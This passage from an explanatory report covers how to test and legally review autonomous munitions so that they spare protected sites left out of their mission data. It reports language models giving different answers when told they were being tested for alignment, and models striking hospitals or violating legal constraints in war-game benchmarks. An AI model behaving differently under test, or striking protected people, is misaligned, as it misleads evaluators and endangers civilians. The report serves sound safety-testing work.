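If the munition also aborts beside open ground, the clinic probably did not cause the abort. Testers can then cover the crescent or remove the queue to find out which cue triggers it. The munition does not have to identify the building as a clinic, because people standing beside the target are a good enough reason to stop. An abort triggered by the gravel of the test range is not justified in the same way.

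Testers should vary four conditions:

- **Cause of absence.** A clinic that nobody recorded and one that planners failed to load look the same to the munition, so one kind of flight covers both. Testers can check the loading step on the ground by cutting entries from a file and seeing whether anyone notices. A wrong entry needs its own flights because it gives the munition false information. So does a late arrival, in which an ambulance pulls up after the munition has examined the yard.
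- **Visibility.** The clinic may be in plain view, partly hidden or entirely behind a wall. In the last case, the munition passes if it treats the area as unexamined and holds back.
- **Time left.** Some flights should leave enough time for a person to answer, and others only enough for an onboard response.
- **Link.** It may work, be absent, or fail after a pause has begun.

Most test flights should have nothing withheld from the mission data, and neither the developers nor the operators should know which flights do. Otherwise, an operator who expects a clinic to be missing from the data will look harder than usual. Software can also behave differently under test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 language models how willing they were to order a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the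 average answer from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. An image classifier may instead react to visual features found only on test ranges, such as the same freshly painted shed in every scene.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, supports this secrecy. It requires an independent test set that developers never receive and that includes examples unlike the training data. The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so a munition trained with reinforcement learning would need other testing standards.

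### From simulation to supervised use

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), no single method gives enough evidence. Tests can cover many situations only by simplifying them, while realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

Simulation comes first because it can cover thousands of different yards, approaches and types of building. It is especially useful for finding the conditions in which the munition's response changes, such as the distance at which it stops detecting the queue. The Department of Defense advises concentrating later, more expensive tests on informative conditions like these, because a test that the software is certain to pass or fail reveals little. Testers also need a separate set of scenes drawn at random from the conditions in which the army will use the munition, because deliberately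 difficult scenes cannot show how often it fails in general.

Next, engineers connect the munition's own computer, and if possible its sensors, to simulated scenes. This hardware-in-the-loop testing shows whether the response comes in time. The drone experiment could not show this because Ullah and colleagues paused the simulation whenever a model was working. The more capable model took a median of 5.7 seconds to answer. The missile in the earlier example, with 8 seconds left, would not have time to wait for such an answer and then turn away.

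Range trials add real weather, sensors and airframes, with an inert payload instead of a warhead. Heated dummies should stand in for the patients, since even an inert munition can kill the person it hits. Testers might manage a few dozen flights, so the main purpose of the trials is to check the simulation. If the munition spares 99 percent of simulated clinics but only 80 percent of mock clinics on the range, the simulation probably contains an error. Testers have to correct it and repeat the simulated runs.

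In supervised use, the munition flies real missions, but a person approves each strike. Testers should not leave a real hospital out of a live munition's data, but they can give an incomplete no-strike list to a second copy of the software that receives the same sensor readings and has no control over the weapon. They then compare the copy's choice with what was there. The copy must record its choice before the operator approves or rejects the strike, so that the operator's judgment isn't counted as the copy's.

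### What to measure

A test report needs at least five measures:

- **Wrongful engagements:** the share of encounters with a withheld entity in which the munition strikes it, or harms it without a person having approved the strike as proportionate. An abort that comes too late counts as a wrongful engagement.
- **False aborts:** the share of encounters with nothing protected in which the munition aborts or pauses anyway.
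- **Pauses:** the number of alerts each operator receives per hour, and how often the operator answers correctly.
- **Time to respond:** the time from when the entity first comes into view until the munition turns away. The slowest responses matter more than the average.
- **Right reason:** the share of correct responses that disappear when testers remove the protected entity.

To see why a single score is not enough, suppose testers compare four versions of the software on 500 encounters with an ambulance that resembles the target truck and 500 with a real target truck. As in the earlier illustration, the penalty is 1,000 for striking an ambulance and 10 for a false abort. The last column applies the same error rates to countryside where one encounter in 1,000 involves an ambulance.

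| Version | Ambulances struck | False aborts | Correct | Cost in the test | Cost per 1,000 encounters in the countryside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aborts | 0 | 500 | 50% | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Always continues | 500 | 0 | 50% | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Cautious | 5 | 50 | 94.5% | 5,500 | 1,009 |
| Bold | 50 | 5 | 94.5% | 50,050 | 200 |

The cautious and bold versions are equally accurate, although the bold one strikes ten times as many ambulances. Weighting the errors by severity does not make the ranking reliable, because it still depends on how common ambulances are, a figure the testers chose when they designed the test. The version that always aborts has the lowest weighted error in the test but the highest in the countryside. There, even a munition that never checks for ambulances scores slightly better than the cautious version.

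An approving official should therefore first set a limit on wrongful engagements, then compare false aborts only among versions that meet it. The version that always aborts will meet any such limit, so the official also needs a limit on false aborts.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the munition spares the withheld entity in all *n* trials. If the trials are independent and its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent, about 3/*n*.

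| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The ten runs without a collision in the drone experiment are compatible with a failure rate of one in four. Sixty range flights, even without a failure, cannot show a rate much below 5 percent.

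A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,750 trials, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. Testers should decide in advance how many failures to allow, because even a reliable munition can fail a trial by chance. One that fails once in 10,000 encounters has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. It has about a 92 percent chance of passing a test of 4,750 trials that allows one failure. Testers also cannot fix the software after a failure and still count the earlier trials, because those trials tested a different version.

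The overall bound does not apply to each condition separately. Three causes of absence, three degrees of visibility, two amounts of time and three states of the link make 54 combinations, so 3,000 trials spread evenly give each about 56. Even if the weapon never fails in one combination, such as a half-hidden late arrival with no link and the shorter time, its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 5 percent.

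#### Why near-identical scenes do not count

A simulator can produce 3,000 trials by taking 30 yards and changing the cloud cover 100 times in each. If the munition's success depends entirely on the yard, these amount to only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Results within a yard are usually partly related. Statisticians express this as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, and estimate the number of independent trials as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of trials and *m* is the number per yard. With 100 trials per yard and a ρ of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 275 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.1 percent. Adding new yards therefore provides much more evidence than adding new clouds. Even trials in 3,000 different yards would share one simulator, and if it draws every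 clinic with unusually sharp edges, all the trials will have the same flaw.

#### What no number of trials can show

The bound applies only to the kinds of scene that testers sampled. Suppose 2 percent of the protected people and places in a war are of types that no tester imagined, and the munition strikes all of that 2 percent. If it fails once in 1,000 encounters with the other types, its overall failure rate is about 2.1 percent, however many trials it passed.

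Testing a munition on types of protected people and places that developers withheld from training gives some evidence of how it will treat unfamiliar ones, but each type counts as roughly one trial. A munition that spares all 20 withheld types could still fail on up to 14 percent of new ones. Even that figure assumes that the unfamiliar types in a real war resemble those testers thought to withhold. Limiting where the munition may search is safer than relying on this estimate.

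### Tests of language models

Much of the published research on how AI systems treat protected targets concerns language models. In Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), three models played out an air war. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, which could choose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, and strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

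Each model played 30 simulations. Gemini-2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of them, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 percent. These samples are small, and Gemini's 5 simulations out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 35 percent. The rate is also much lower when counted per choice. Gemini averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation, or about one in 280 choices if every country used all its actions. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes.

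A newer benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), puts 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law, rules of engagement and ethics to language models, whose average scores ranged from 81 to 95 percent. It tests whether a model can pick the right rule from a list, but not whether the model will follow that rule during an attack. It also counts every refusal to answer as a failure. That is reasonable for an adviser answering a legal question, but tuning a munition to the same score would train it to treat declining as always wrong.

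In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to plan operations in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The models complied with between 31 percent (a small model) and 92 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the legal constraints. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent of the violations. Models that identified more of the relevant constraints also violated fewer, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint.

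Li and colleagues also removed sentences from the scenarios to imitate missing intelligence. Once more than 40 percent of the text was missing, the models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. They often relied on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers. This resembles the missing-clinic problem more closely than anything in the other two benchmarks. However, the researchers drew this finding from reading the models' answers and do not report how often it happened. The scores that fell as text was removed measured tactical quality, not harm to civilians.

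#### What the results say about weapons

These results apply more directly to planning software at a headquarters than to a munition. When a language model chooses "civilian hospital" from a menu, the target is already labelled as a hospital. A munition's main difficulty is identifying a hospital from an image. A model can therefore pass the menu test and still overlook the clinic, while an image classifier that cannot answer legal questions might detect the queue. The scores also go out of date quickly, and developers have already replaced most of the models.

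One result does apply to weapons that carry language models. To fit a model into a small computer, developers often compress it by storing its internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues reduced three small models from 16 bits per number to 4, the models' legal compliance fell from 31–38.5 percent to 7.5–14.5 percent. Compression may affect an image classifier less, but testers should not assume so. They need to test the compressed version that the weapon will carry. In its manual, the Department of Defense also tells evaluators to consider the effects of compression.

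### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not set a procedure or standard of proof for this review, or require the state to publish the result. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a set of automated legal controls, acknowledges that they do not remove the need for a review.

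The review of an autonomous munition has to cover its behaviour as well as its design and normal use, because software handles part of the judgment that a soldier would make. A rifle review can concentrate on design and normal use because a soldier will judge each shot. The behaviour to be reviewed includes the ability to cancel an attack, which Jensen considers essential. The ICRC warns that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it works after activation, because its user can no longer predict its effects. A reviewer should therefore insist that the munition cannot retrain itself in flight.

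The reviewer should also demand:

- a statement of the targets, places and periods for which the army wants approval;
- the results of withheld-entity tests for each type of entity and each condition, as well as the total;
- an explanation of every wrongful engagement, including those in early simulations;
- a demonstration of what the munition does when the link fails, a sensor fails or a check gives no result.

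The law does not set an acceptable rate of wrongful engagements, such as one in 1,000, so comparing the munition with people would help. The Department of Defense recommends human performance as a benchmark for autonomous systems, and testers could show trained crews the same scenes with the same entries missing from the mission data. But even if the munition does better than a tired crew, using it may still be unlawful if the army has a safer weapon available that would achieve the same result.

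A reviewer could approve the munition for some targets and places but not for others. The Department of Defense describes a similar approach, in which autonomous systems are certified for individual tasks and certification is withheld where there is too little evidence.

#### When an update needs another review

The treaty does not specify when a software update makes a weapon new. A workable rule is to repeat the legal review whenever an update allows a strike that the previous review ruled out or did not cover, or when new tests undermine the evidence behind that review. The table applies this rule.

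| Change | Repeat withheld-entity tests? | Repeat legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Newer no-strike list in the same format | No, but check the loaded file | No |
| Retrained or compressed classifier | Yes | If it makes more errors or new kinds of error |
| Higher threshold for aborting | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing instead of aborting when no answer comes | Yes | Yes |
| New target profile, such as utility trucks | Yes | Yes |
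| Same software in a new region | Yes, with local buildings | Yes, unless the approval already covers the region |

American policy is clearer about requiring new tests than about requiring a new legal review. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, Directive 3000.09 requires testing after changes to make sure the changes have not degraded critical safety features. It also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. The department's manual adds that programme managers must define what will trigger new testing after the weapon enters service.

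Under the same directive, developers should be able to reprogram the software rapidly. In a war, they may want to issue an update every week. They can repeat thousands of simulated trials overnight, but repeating a season of range flights would take too long. One solution is to agree beforehand on a narrow class of updates that can be approved on simulation alone, such as those that can only make the munition abort more often. If an update causes trouble, the army needs a way to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode, which the manual also mentions.

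### Logs for reconstructing an encounter

If the munition strikes the clinic, investigators will need to know whether it failed to detect the building, detected it and continued, or tried to abort too late. The log should contain:

- the software version, the mission data exactly as loaded, and the age of the no-strike list;
- sensor readings from before the clinic came into view until the munition struck or turned away;
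- each object the software detected, with its scores, and the areas that no sensor examined;
- the result and time of each check, and the rule that determined the response;
- the state of the link, and every message sent or received;
- what the operator saw and answered, and when;
- where the munition came down and the state of its fuze.

The record should also include people's earlier decisions. The system proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* records who authorised an engagement and under which legal instrument. It also blocks engagements outside the mission plan, but that would not protect the clinic, because the plan includes the attack on the vehicle.

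A log stored only on board will usually be lost when the munition explodes. Investigators would then have records from munitions that aborted and landed, but none from those that struck, the ones they need most. The munition should therefore transmit its log as it flies. If the link is poor, it can send a short summary of its detections and checks, with one image of the target's surroundings. If there is no link, another platform nearby may be able to store the summary. Otherwise, the official has to decide whether to allow strikes that nobody can reconstruct.

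A log also cannot fully show why a learned network acted as it did. It may record "possible medical site" as the trigger when the network was reacting to the gravel. Investigators can test this by replaying the recorded images with the clinic edited out, as in the matched runs.

### Checklist for an approving official

Before approving the munition, the official should have written answers to these questions:

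1. For which targets, places and periods is the army requesting approval, and what prevents use outside them?
2. Who chose the limits on wrongful engagements and false aborts, and did they do so before seeing the results?
3. Did people independent of the developers choose the withheld entities and keep them secret?
4. How many different sites and types of protected entity did the tests include, and what is the upper bound on the failure rate after allowing for similar scenes?
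5. What are the worst results for any single type or condition, and does the approval exclude it?
6. Do the correct responses disappear when testers remove the protected entity?
7. What does the munition do if no answer comes, a wall blocks its view or two instructions conflict?
8. How often did real operators answer correctly in the time available, with their normal number of alerts?
9. Did the range flights agree with the simulation, and if not, what did testers change?
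10. Did the legal reviewer examine the same version of the software that the army will load?
11. Will a usable log survive a strike when the link is jammed?
12. Which updates, incidents or changes of location suspend the approval, and who has the authority to ground the munition?
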